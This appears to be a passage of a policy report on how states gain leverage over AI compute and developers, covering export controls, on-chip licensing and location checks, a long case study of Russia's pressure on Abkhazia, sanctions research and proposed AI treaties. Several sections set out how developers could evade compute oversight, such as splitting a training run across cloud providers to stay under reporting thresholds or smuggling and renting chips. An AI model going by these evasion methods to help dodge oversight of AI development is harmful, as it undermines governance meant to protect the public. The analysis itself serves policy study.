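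For each of 193 countries, the researchers asked an AI search tool whether the country had any "sovereign compute projects". They checked the news articles, government announcements and industry reports themselves and recorded 26 facts about each project. The sample covers $360 billion of existing and planned investment. A search worded this way may be more likely to find projects that governments advertise than ordinary commercial ones, so the shares below may not hold for all data centres.

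| Basis of the claim | Who can make it | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The host country | The United States has 54% of world capacity, an outside estimate that the study cites |
| Operator | The operator's home country | Outside the United States, American companies run 48% of the investment value and companies from the host country 11%; 36% has no known operator |
| Chip origin | The country whose export law covers the chips | Every AI project with information on its chips used American designs |

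The researchers combined the first two claims to estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the United States has some authority over:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76.

For AI data centres, where American companies run 56% of the value abroad, the result is 80%. Both figures assume that American companies run none of the projects whose operator is unknown. If they ran all of them, the overall figure would be about 93%. But there is little public information on Chinese data centres, so even 76% could be too high.

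However, a state that claims authority over compute abroad does not necessarily control it. Washington could order an American company to cut off a customer in Frankfurt, but Germany could forbid the company to obey. The researchers expect that the United States would have to negotiate such cases with the host governments.

A host country can also try to keep foreign operators out. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty and aims to restrict non-EU companies from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive work. This would weaken American claims based on who operates the infrastructure, but not those based on the chips, because European operators would still need to buy them from Nvidia or another American designer. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a University of Oxford study found almost all AI infrastructure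 runs on one company's chips.

### What each lever reveals and how precisely it works

A regulator with territorial leverage can ask about the product itself. South Korea found out where DeepSeek was sending users' prompts, and the European Commission can demand a developer's risk assessments. A government that only tracks chips learns where they are, how much electricity they use and perhaps what kind of work they are doing. Ansari's hardware paper reports that software could identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested whether the software still works when customers disguise their activity, and even a perfect detector of this kind could not distinguish a model for designing vaccines from one for designing pathogens.

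Territorial measures can also be more precise than restrictions on compute. Italy's competition authority got DeepSeek to add a warning below its chat box, whereas refusing to sell chips affects everything the buyer would have used them for. A cloud provider can be more selective than a chip supplier because it can suspend one customer and keep serving the others in the same building.

### How quickly they work and how long they last

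DeepSeek's app left Italian app stores within a day of the Garante's first letter, though collecting a fine from a company can take years. A refusal to sell chips takes longer to have an effect, because the buyer keeps the ones it has. But global supply is growing so fast that a buyer without new chips soon falls behind. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about 60% of AI computing power ever sold is less than a year old, so a buyer that gets no new chips for a year loses about 60% of its share of the world total.

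Territorial leverage over a company lasts as long as the company wants to do business in the territory, whereas compute leverage lasts only until the target can get comparable chips elsewhere. Using compute leverage also gives the target a reason to look for other suppliers. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own innovation, while very lax ones let the rival keep evading them. Richardson and colleagues suggest that authority over data-centre operators may become more important to the United States as other countries find substitutes for American chips.

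### Evading controls on computing power

People can get around a national block with a VPN, and a company can leave the country. Developers can evade controls on computing power through smuggling and renting, and also by dividing a training run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees enough to report. According to an analysis by the think tank RAND that Ansari cites, the developers of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, could in theory have disguised the work as 58 runs of 10²² operations each.

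Training a model on computers in different places is also becoming easier. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small, and it is unclear whether the method can match the largest data centres. If it can, governments will find large training runs much harder to detect.

Better algorithms also weaken any limit based on a fixed amount of computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and concludes that governments will have to monitor ever more computing power to detect the same capability. At that rate, the American threshold of 12 million TPP for renting chips to Chinese companies would have to fall to 4 million after a year to stay as restrictive.

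### Controls built into the chips

A seller loses much of its leverage once the chips arrive. Some researchers therefore want to build hardware controls that would still work after the sale. Ansari rates twenty ways to govern computing hardware by how close they are to use. The methods governments can use now are mostly administrative, such as export controls, inspections and cloud billing records. Methods that would let a government act on a chip in another country are further from use.

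| Control | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Trusted servers time a chip's replies to a signal | Near-term, using software |
| Computing meter | The chip counts the operations it performs | Needs research and development |
| Off-switch | The chip stops or slows down when its licence expires | Needs research and development |
| Joint approval | A training run starts only if several parties sign for it | Speculative |

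The location check relies on the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within four milliseconds, the signal took at most two milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 600 kilometres and cannot be in China. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. It would help find diverted chips but would not detect renting.

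One design for an off-switch puts thousands of security circuits on each chip. Each circuit has an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the circuit disables part of the chip unless the owner gets a new signed licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. In another design, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance.

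This would greatly increase the seller's leverage. In the earlier example of a Gulf company buying 100,000 chips, the United States could take away only 20,000 units of value after the last delivery, because a chip without American support kept four-fifths of its value. If the chips dropped to 1% of their performance and lost value in proportion, the United States could take away 99,000 units.

Many governments would object to depending on a foreign licence for their computing power, and some might prefer slower Chinese chips that don't need one. Ansari thinks these political objections are at least as serious as the technical ones. A state could also try to break the licensing lock. Its laboratories might be able to alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be impractical, so Ansari considers a hidden weakness inserted during manufacturing the greater danger.

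Time may be the biggest problem. One estimate is that an on-chip computing meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. After those five and a half to eight years, chip manufacturing may be less concentrated and governments less able to insist on such features.

### Operators who never enter the regulator's market

Suppose a company abroad runs a model on its own servers and sells access to criminals who attack European firms. It has no European customers, so Europe has no sales to block.

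In *Beyond Training*, Ansari also rates his twenty controls against such uncooperative operators. He finds nine adequate if the operator has few resources, two if it has moderate resources, and none if it has the resources of a state. Three would still be partly effective in that last case: hardware that proves what software it is running, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of tools, and limits on how many requests a user can make. Most of the others depend on a cooperative cloud platform, which an operator with its own servers does not need.

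These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person checked how ready seven of the controls were for use, but apparently not how well they would resist an uncooperative operator. The general pattern is still plausible, because nobody can enforce a filter on a server whose owner is free to remove it.

Neither compute nor territory gives a state much leverage over an operator that has its own hardware, a downloaded open-weight model and no customers in that state. Compute leverage can affect such an operator only if it needs new chips from a supplier that obeys export controls. The operator's host government could still act, if it wanted to.

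### What a supply cut-off would do

Suppose that an actor has a tenth of the computing power that the leading developer uses to train a model, and then cannot get any more chips. It keeps its existing chips and benefits from better algorithms. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, the actor can match today's leading training run after t years, where

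aᵗ = 10, or t = ln 10 ÷ ln a.

If algorithms need three times less computing power each year, this takes 2.1 years. If they need six times less, it takes 1.3.

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The sixfold rate is the central estimate of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which put the results of 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Its estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, largely because only three families of models were suitable for estimating how capability grows with computing power.

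Meanwhile, the leading developer keeps buying chips. If the computing power it uses for training grows by a factor of g each year, its advantage over the actor grows from 10 to 10 × gᵗ after t years. The rate of algorithmic progress does not affect this advantage at a given time, because both sides use the better algorithms.

Epoch AI estimates that g has been about 5 since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Growth may slow because part of it came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's computing power, and Epoch AI notes that once that share is large, their growth will depend more on total chip production. The last column below therefore uses 2.5, the current growth rate of chip sales.

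| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time to match today's leading run | Leader's advantage by then, g = 5 | Leader's advantage by then, g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the 2024 estimate) | 3.9 years | 5,100 times | 350 times |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 290 times | 70 times |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 80 times | 30 times |
| 50-fold (fast end of the 2025 estimate) | 0.6 years | 26 times | 17 times |

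The actor reaches the leader's current level in every row, but the leader's advantage also grows from the original factor of ten. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes both results. Better algorithms let more actors reach a given capability (the "access effect") and let the actors with the most computing power reach new capabilities first (the "performance effect").

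Capability does not rise in proportion to computing power. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a tenfold difference in computing power corresponds to about 0.4 points and a 290-fold difference to about 0.95, if the average relationship in the three model families holds. GPT-5 scores 1.05 points above GPT-4. In the threefold case, the actor's disadvantage would therefore grow from moderate to almost as large as the difference between those two models.

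The actor might catch up more slowly than the table suggests. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, the threefold case would take 2.3 years instead of 2.1. It might not learn of improvements that the leading companies keep secret. Algorithmic progress also seems to help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improved less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023 for small training runs, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold overall. The paper's experiments used very small models, though, and an actor with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still be a large developer.

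The actor might also catch up faster. If its training runs normally took three months and it extended one to nine, algorithms would need to supply only a 3.3-fold saving, and it could start that run after 1.1 years. If it doubled its computing power each year with domestic or smuggled chips, it would match today's leading run in 1.3 years, even with algorithms improving at the threefold rate. The leader's advantage would still grow 2.5-fold a year if g were 5.

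Cutting off an actor's chips is therefore more certain to weaken its position relative to the leader than to limit its absolute capability. The actor falls further behind as long as the leader's computing power grows faster than its own. When it reaches a particular dangerous capability depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is much less certain.

An actor outside a state's reach may not need to train the model itself. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. An actor with enough chips to run such a model could download it and have those capabilities sooner than in almost any row of the table.

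## Dependence on an outside patron

An actor that loses its suppliers usually looks for new ones, as Chinese AI companies have done with Huawei's chips. If only one state is willing to help, that state can ask for a lot in return. The best example from outside AI is Abkhazia, a Black Sea territory of about 200,000 people that broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s. It relies on Russia for much of its budget, its winter electricity and its military protection.

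### How Abkhazia came to rely on Russia

Georgia lost control of Abkhazia in a war in 1992–93, during which the Abkhaz side expelled some 250,000 Georgian civilians. After a short war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised Abkhazia and another breakaway territory, South Ossetia, as independent states. Only a few other countries did the same, including Nicaragua, Venezuela and later Syria. The Carnegie Endowment's *Enhancing the EU’s Engagement With Separatist Territories* (2017) observes that Russian recognition left both territories more isolated than before.

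Georgia also tried to stop other countries from trading with Abkhazia. In August 2009 its coast guard detained a Turkish tanker carrying fuel there, and a Georgian court sentenced the captain to 24 years in prison. *Engagement without Recognition* (Cooley and Mitchell, 2010) reports that he went free after Turkey protested. Georgian law still forbids economic activity in the territory without the government's written permission. Georgia could not enforce the embargo at Abkhazia's border with Russia, so it mainly kept out Russia's competitors.

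Russia's help came with agreements that gave it control of important assets. Cooley and Mitchell describe those that the two sides signed or planned in 2009:

| Area | What Abkhazia received | What Russia received |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Protection against Georgia | Use of bases for 49 years, with its troops exempt from Abkhaz criminal law and taxes |
| Borders | Russian border troops | Sole control of guarding the border |
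| Transport | Investment and loans | Management of the railways and Sukhumi airport for ten years |
| Oil | Fuel sold by the state company Rosneft | Rights to explore the Abkhaz seabed for five years |

The Abkhaz government signed the border agreement without submitting it to parliament, and some deputies and journalists objected. But most Abkhaz were grateful to Russia, because they no longer feared a Georgian attack.

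Russian journalists interviewed by Cooley and Mitchell said that Russia accounted for up to 95% of Abkhazia's trade by 2010. Russia also paid for more than half of Abkhazia's central budget by then, and that share has changed little since. In 2025 Russian aid was 8.38 billion roubles, or 49% of the 17.09 billion in revenue, according to Абхазия-Информ's *Сведения об исполнении Республиканского бюджета за 2025 г* (2026). The aid was 39% of the larger state budget of 21.73 billion roubles given in Interfax's *Российская финансовая помощь Абхазии в 2025 году выросла почти на 20%*.

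The figures for 2024 are less certain. Interfax quotes Abkhazia's finance minister as putting aid at 7.06 billion roubles that year, while Sputnik Абхазия's *Структура доходов бюджета Абхазии за 2024 и 2025 годы* (2026) gives 3.7 billion. The lower figure fits the accounts of the smaller budget, so the minister may have included money that did not pass through it. By either figure, aid rose in 2025, after a year in which Russia had used it to pressure the Abkhaz government.

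### Russia's demands in 2024

Russia was to suspend its aid to Abkhazia from 1 September 2024 until Abkhazia met three conditions, according to a leaked record of a meeting on 19 August between Dmitry Kozak, a senior Kremlin official, and Abkhazia's president, Aslan Bzhania (AbkhazWorld, *Protocol of the meeting*, 2024, unofficial translation). Abkhazia had to ratify an agreement on enforcing court and arbitration decisions in business disputes, bring into force an agreement on Russian investment projects, and let Russian investors buy apartments.

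According to the same record, Russia would supply winter electricity only at commercial prices. Bzhania was to report which deputies and opposition leaders held Russian citizenship and were harming Russian interests, so that Moscow could consider revoking their citizenship.

Later events support the record's authenticity. On 3 September Abkhazia's foreign minister confirmed that Russia had stopped contributing to the salaries of doctors, teachers and police, and had raised the question of commercial electricity prices (Interfax's *Russia suspends financing of some payments to Abkhazia* (2024)). Russia also revoked two protest leaders' passports that winter, according to Vartanyan's *Moscow Has Run Out of Patience in Abkhazia* (2025). This effectively trapped them in Abkhazia, because hardly any country accepts Abkhaz passports.

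Property was the most sensitive subject. Abkhazia has long banned the sale of real estate to foreigners. University of Tartu researchers explain that a proposed law would have got around the ban by classifying 100,000 new apartments, about one for every two residents, as commercial property. The Abkhaz parliament rejected the law in July 2024.

The investment agreement the two governments reached that October raised similar fears. Companies investing at least 2 billion roubles (about $20 million) could receive land and own what they built on it. Opponents expected small local businesses to collapse and wealthy foreigners to take over valuable land (Górecki 2024, *Abkhazia*). Protesters occupied government buildings on 15 November, and Bzhania resigned four days later. The protesters insisted they were not against Russia, and some chanted its name at rallies.

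On 3 December parliament rejected the agreement with no votes in favour (RFE/RL's *Georgia's Abkhazia Lawmakers Reject 'Enslaving' Investment Deal With Russia*). Three days later the acting president, Badra Gunba, said that Russia had suspended all its contributions except those for pensions. The Abkhaz authorities claimed that Moscow was withholding 1.8 billion roubles. They closed schools for a week to save electricity and shut down the internet overnight to stop people mining cryptocurrency (The Moscow Times' *Energy Crisis Grips Abkhazia After Russian Investment Deal Scrapped*, 2024).

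Vartanyan writes that Moscow caused the blackouts by cutting off electricity over unpaid bills, leaving residents with two hours of power a day. *Abkhazia sees the Kremlin's dark side* (Benson, 2024) attributes them to low water at Abkhazia's only hydroelectric plant and a lack of money to buy Russian power. Benson's account is more convincing because the plant runs short of water every winter. But Russia made the shortage much worse by demanding commercial prices while withholding the money Abkhazia needed to pay them.

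Russia began sending free electricity in late December. In early February 2025 Gunba, by then a candidate for president, visited Moscow and promised to revise the investment agreement. Nine days before the election, Russia then announced that it would resume aid, including 343 million roubles for public salaries (Meduza's *Russia strikes new aid deal with Abkhazia* (2025)). Gunba won the runoff on 1 March with 54.7% of the vote (Górecki (2025), in *Abkhazia*).

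Abkhazia's parliament refused Russia's demand even though Abkhazia had a great deal to lose and almost nobody else to turn to. In the inequality (1 − s)L > c, the cost of complying, c, must have seemed very high to deputies who thought they were giving up their coastline for good. After five months without most of its aid, Abkhazia had promised only to revise the agreement. Russia had more success in influencing who would govern. Vartanyan considers Gunba an unlikely frontrunner before the Kremlin backed him, but the candidate Vladimir Putin personally endorsed in 2004 lost.

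### The proposal for engagement without recognition

In May 2010 the American political scientists Alexander Cooley and Lincoln Mitchell proposed a different policy to the US government in a memorandum, *Georgia's Territorial Integrity*. They developed it that October in *Engagement without Recognition*. They argued that the United States and the EU should never recognise Abkhazia as independent but should still deal with its people, businesses and officials.

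Their main reason was that isolation gave the Abkhaz a choice between Russia and a return to Georgia. The Abkhaz would always choose Russia, so isolation sped up Russia's takeover of the territory. The West also had no leverage, because it provided nothing it could threaten to withdraw. With other partners, the Abkhaz could bargain harder with Moscow over assets such as railways and land.

The effect on a patron's price can be shown with the figures used earlier for a company that a state cuts off. Suppose that it loses L = 100, that a patron can replace s = 0.8 of this, and that complying with the state's demand would cost c = 30. With the patron's help, refusing still costs the company 20. If the patron charges more than 10 for its help, the company does better to comply, so the patron can ask for at most

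c − (1 − s)L = 30 − 20 = 10.

Now suppose the state excludes the company permanently, whatever it does. Complying no longer helps, and the company would lose 100 without the patron. The patron can now charge up to

sL = 80.

Abkhazia was closer to the second case, because most of its residents would not accept Georgian rule on any terms. Cooley and Mitchell wanted to give it another option that did not require settling its status first.

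They proposed that Western governments issue visas to the Abkhaz, if necessary on their unrecognised passports, as Britain and the United States already did for residents of Northern Cyprus. The EU would open an information office in Sukhumi, the capital. A ferry would run to Trabzon in Turkey, and Sukhumi airport would have as many flights to Istanbul as to Moscow. Development banks would look for projects linking Abkhazia with its neighbours, including Georgia.

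At first these contacts would not depend on progress in peace talks. Later, once the Abkhaz had something to lose, Western governments could attach conditions. This reverses the usual order, in which a state demands a concession before it will deal with someone.

Cooley and Mitchell expected Russia either to tolerate the new contacts or to pressure the Abkhaz into refusing them, which would cause resentment and weaken Russia's influence. They thought the policy worthwhile either way. But they did not allow for Russia offering Abkhazia more than the West did.

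### Georgia's objections

The Georgian government feared "creeping recognition". If foreign governments and organisations dealt with Abkhaz officials and helped them build working institutions, Abkhazia might start to look like a state, and other countries might eventually recognise it. Georgians pointed to Kosovo, where years of international involvement preceded recognition by dozens of countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment, most scholars regard Kosovo as exceptional and think Northern Cyprus is a better comparison, because outside engagement there has reduced tension without bringing recognition.

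Georgia also objected on moral grounds. The Georgians who fled or were expelled still could not return, and closer relations might reward the people who had driven them out. Cooley and Mitchell shared this concern, which is one reason they ruled out recognition.

In 2010 Georgia published its own engagement strategy, which required contacts to go through its government. Georgia offered the Abkhaz a neutral travel document that did not require them to accept Georgian citizenship. Almost nobody took it, partly because applicants had to collect it in Georgian-controlled territory. In *A direct route to engagement*, Cooley and Mitchell argued that Western policy should not depend on Georgia's approval, though in practice it largely did.

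### What the EU's policy achieved

The EU had adopted a similar policy in December 2009, ten months before Cooley and Mitchell's article appeared, and gave much the same reasons. The EU Institute for Security Studies' *The EU’s non-recognition and engagement policy towards Abkhazia and South Ossetia* warns that without contacts the EU would have no rewards or penalties to use and would push the territories closer to Russia. South Ossetia refused almost all contact, so the EU could apply the policy only in Abkhazia.

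By early 2017 the EU had spent almost €40 million on projects in Abkhazia. The projects repaired houses and water facilities, supported health care and helped search for people missing since the war. But other organisations ran many of them, and most Abkhaz did not know that the EU was paying. The EU never opened its planned information centre or restored the railway to Georgia. It also decided not to publish a report on human rights in Abkhazia that its officials had hoped would lead to closer engagement, according to *Georgia Thwarts EU Engagement with Abkhazia*.

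Russia spent far more on Abkhazia than the West did. A senior Abkhaz official told Cooley and Mitchell to expect $120 million in Russian budget support for 2010 alone. In 2014 Russia and Abkhazia signed a treaty of alliance that promised further money and gave Russia a formal role in security policy. In PONARS Eurasia's *Was the West's Engagement with Abkhazia Doomed to Fail*, the political scientist Eiki Berg compares the treaty's initial cost of about $112 million with Western engagement, which a former Abkhaz president put at no more than $15 million a year.

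Berg considers the Western policy a failure. He says it alienated the Abkhaz, who saw it as a way of meeting Georgia's demands, and that Western diplomats never solved practical problems such as paying local staff without direct bank transfers. The Carnegie Endowment calls the policy "modestly successful" because it kept some contacts open without damaging relations with Georgia.

Both judgements are reasonable because they apply different tests. If the aim was to reduce dependence on Russia, Berg is right that the policy failed. But the EU tried only a small and cautious version of what Cooley and Mitchell had proposed, so the policy's failure does not show that flights to Istanbul or a ferry to Turkey would have made no difference. Their plan would still have had trouble competing with Russia's military protection, because the West was never going to offer protection of its own. In February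 2025 the EU said it would continue the policy (EEAS's *Georgia* (2025)).

### How often sanctions work

Abkhazia is one case, but political scientists have also counted how often economic pressure succeeds. In the best-known count, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott scored each case from 1 to 4 on two things: how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted, and how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and called a result of 9 or more a success. In the 1990 edition, 40 of 115 cases, or about a third, were successes.

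Robert Pape re-examined those 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five as successes. In his view, force had settled 18 of them, the target had not given in to the demand in eight, six were not economic sanctions, and three were impossible to judge. By his count, sanctions succeeded in 5 out of 115 cases, or about 4%.

Pape applies a strict test and gives sanctions no credit when military force also played a part, while Hufbauer and his colleagues are more generous and count partial results. Scoring cases this way leaves a lot of room for judgement. For example, a researcher could score Russia's pressure on Abkhazia as a failure because parliament rejected the agreement, or as a partial success because the next president promised to revise it.

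Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) compares the commercial and political help that sanctioned states get from third countries. Merchants in the United Arab Emirates traded with Iran for profit, for example, while the Soviet Union gave Cuba aid for political reasons. Aid is expensive, so few states provide it for long. Commercial help is more common and often comes from the sanctioning state's allies, which can expect that state to hesitate before punishing them.

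#### Threats that never become sanctions

All these counts have a selection problem. If a threat works, the sanctioning state never has to carry it out, so the case does not appear in a list of sanctions. The remaining targets had already decided they could withstand sanctions.

Belarus may be an example. Russia wanted it to recognise Abkhazia and South Ossetia, but Belarus refused. According to the Carnegie Endowment, President Alexander Lukashenko said that in 2009 the EU's foreign policy chief personally threatened him with sanctions if he agreed. If the threat caused the refusal, it worked without the EU imposing sanctions, so a count of imposed sanctions would miss it. But Lukashenko may have had his own reasons for refusing, and blaming the EU would have been convenient.

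An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose states threaten 100 targets with sanctions and 40 give in at once. The states then sanction the other 60, and 12 of those give in. A list of imposed sanctions would show 12 successes out of 60, or 20%, but the policy of threatening sanctions and then imposing them succeeded in 52 cases out of 100.

Counting threats as well does not completely remove the problem. Governments avoid threats they expect to fail, some targets comply before anyone threatens them, and private threats may never become public. A regulator therefore can't use either the 34% or the 4% as the probability that its own threat against an AI developer will work.

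### Dependence through supply

Abkhazia turned to Russia because of its isolation, but it needs Russian electricity because of cryptocurrency mining. For more than thirty years, Abkhazia and Georgia have shared the Inguri hydroelectric plant, which lies on the line between them. Georgia takes 60% of the power and Abkhazia 40%. JAMnews' *Russia provides Abkhazia with additional free electricity for February* reports that Abkhazia's share was enough until about 2020, when mining drove up consumption.

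Abkhazia has since cut its yearly consumption from 3 billion to 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours, but it still runs short in winter. In October 2025 it had to start paying market prices for Russian electricity, which it could not afford. Russia then provided free electricity for January 2026, and Gunba had to travel to Moscow to ask for more in February. Because Russia grants electricity a month at a time, it can withdraw it quickly. The United States similarly keeps more leverage over Gulf buyers when it licenses chips in small shipments.

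The aid also remains conditional. In December 2025, Russia and Abkhazia signed a new aid agreement for 2026–2030, with 6 billion roubles planned for the first year (Абхазия-Информ's *Парламент ратифицировал Соглашение о социально-экономической помощи Абхазии на 2026-2030 годы* (2026)). At an investment forum in April 2026, Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin official responsible for Abkhazia, said that Russia "helps those who do something themselves". OC Media's *How an international economic forum highlighted Abkhazia’s dependency on Russia* (2026) interprets this as a move away from unconditional support. It adds that Russia has continued to strip opposition figures of their citizenship.

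A patron can also fail to deliver even when it is not trying to apply pressure. In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian refineries contributed to a fuel shortage that spread to Abkhazia. Petrol stations limited sales, and Gunba reserved the remaining fuel for hospitals, security forces and essential services (The Messenger's *Kobakhidze Confirms Fuel Reached Occupied Abkhazia Amid Shortage* (2026)).

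Some of the replacement fuel came from Georgia. A private company, Solidus, had delivered about 680 tonnes by 18 August. Georgia's prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, first said the government had no part in supplying it, but a week later he confirmed that the government had approved the shipments and described the aim as "the restoration of trust" (The Messenger's *Kobakhidze Says Government Approved Fuel Shipments to Abkhazia* (2026)). Critics objected that the fuel might reach Russian bases.

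The deliveries were small and do not show that Abkhazia is moving closer to Georgia. They were possible at short notice because Solidus already traded across the line with Georgian permission. A complete embargo would have left no company able to make them.

Buyers of computing power can become dependent in the same way without anyone isolating them, because so many data centres outside the United States have American operators or chips. A European hospital that runs its software on an American cloud could lose access through no fault of its own if the US government orders the provider to stop serving it, the provider cuts it off to avoid a legal risk to itself, or the service fails for technical reasons.

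A second supplier reduces this risk only if the customer can switch to it. A hospital that has tested its software with another provider might move in days, while one that has built everything around a single company's services could need much longer. Keeping a second system ready costs money every year, and it may never be needed, so many organisations will be tempted to do without one.

### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

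An AI developer can move its headquarters, staff and computing to another country, as PimEyes did when it left Europe, whereas Abkhazia cannot move away from Georgia or Russia. A developer with several possible hosts can bargain with each of them, which limits what any one patron can demand. A developer that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips is less able to do this, because few places have them. Data-centre operators are even less mobile, and host countries such as Malaysia cannot move at all.

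Military protection also matters much less to a company than it did to Abkhazia. The Abkhaz accepted Russian bases because they feared another war, and no amount of Western trade would have removed that fear. A developer mostly needs chips, electricity, money and customers, which the regulator's country may be able to offer. Engagement could therefore work better with a developer than it did with Abkhazia, provided the regulator offers something comparable to what the patron supplies.

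A developer that gets its chips from a patron stays dependent on it, because chips fail or become outdated within a few years. The patron has to keep supplying them and can renew its demands each time. Chips are therefore more like Abkhazia's winter electricity than a repaired road, which remains useful after the donor leaves. Published model weights are more like the road because a patron cannot take them back.

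The fear of creeping recognition applies only weakly to AI regulation. Officials who negotiate with a developer that ignores their rules may make it look respectable and encourage others to hold out for similar treatment. But a regulator can license one product for a year and decline to renew it, whereas a state that has recognised a territory's independence finds it hard to withdraw that recognition. Regulators can therefore experiment with limited dealings at less risk than Georgia could.

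## Proposed AI treaties and the states that stay out

A treaty on AI would face the same problem as a national law, because some states would stay outside it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The members can still choose to trade with that state, to refuse to trade with it, or to try to stop it by force.

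Many environmental treaties contain rules about states that have not joined. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) describes two common kinds. One requires members to encourage other states to join, and the other requires members to restrict trade with non-members that do not meet the treaty's requirements. The usual example of trade restrictions is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

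### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The original text of the Montreal Protocol, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. From 1993, it also barred developing-country parties from exporting the chemicals to non-parties. The parties were to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, and those that did not object to the list had to ban imports of these products from non-parties.

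A country that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers, and the loss grew as others joined. Suppose a country's trade in these goods is worth 100 a year and following the protocol would cost it 40. If members account for 30% of that trade, staying out costs 30, which is less than the cost of joining. Once members account for 60%, staying out costs 60, so the country does better to join. When it joins, staying out becomes more costly for the remaining countries.

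The restrictions also stopped chemical companies from moving their factories to a non-party and selling the output back to members. Brack, who has written on the protocol's trade provisions, reports that negotiators later disagreed about which purpose mattered more. Some had mainly wanted more countries to join, while others saw that as a side effect of keeping factories from moving.

A non-party could avoid the restrictions without joining if it submitted data and a meeting of the members found that it was following the rules. The list of decisions containing UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* includes one on applying this exemption to Colombia. The amended text published by UNEP is stricter with members that accept only some of the rules, treating a member as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted.

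Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol. As the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* notes, negotiators worried that developing countries might not be able to afford to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to help them. Companies also developed substitutes for the chemicals. Universal membership is therefore consistent with the trade restrictions having worked, but it doesn't show how much was due to them rather than to the fund or the substitutes.

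### Chips and benefits in return for safety rules

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not meet the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. To qualify, a state would have to regulate its largest training runs and keep track of its chips. A state that broke the rules would lose access but could regain it.

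The restriction would cover only about one in 400,000 chips, so a non-party could still buy phones, cars and ordinary servers. Belfield argues that members would not want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by regulating them less, because such a country would undercut their safety rules and their companies. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had the same worry about chemical factories.

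Belfield would introduce the agreement in stages. Governments would first set up a registry of advanced chips, which might need reports from only six companies. They would then audit suppliers and require security features in the chips. They would withhold chips from states without safeguards only in the last stage. He expects countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent such limits. The UAE would now have more reason to resent them, because its approved buyers already get American chips without such conditions.

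In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) puts more weight on rewards. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits and keep dangerous systems from non-members. Poorer members could choose among subsidised access to models, computing capacity to run them, help in adapting them to local needs, and cash. O'Keefe warns that a country must not be able to collect chips and model weights and then leave. This is a reason to give it access to models that run elsewhere, because the other members can withdraw that access.

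Both proposals rely on the United States and its allies to control the supply of chips. Belfield thinks his proposed agency would probably start without China. O'Keefe leaves the question open but concedes that his agreement "would be seriously weakened" if China built its own chip industry and remained outside.

### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. In November 2025 its governance team published a complete draft treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades.

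The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. The draft limits training by the number of operations a run takes:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only listed techniques |
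| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the coalition's technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology |

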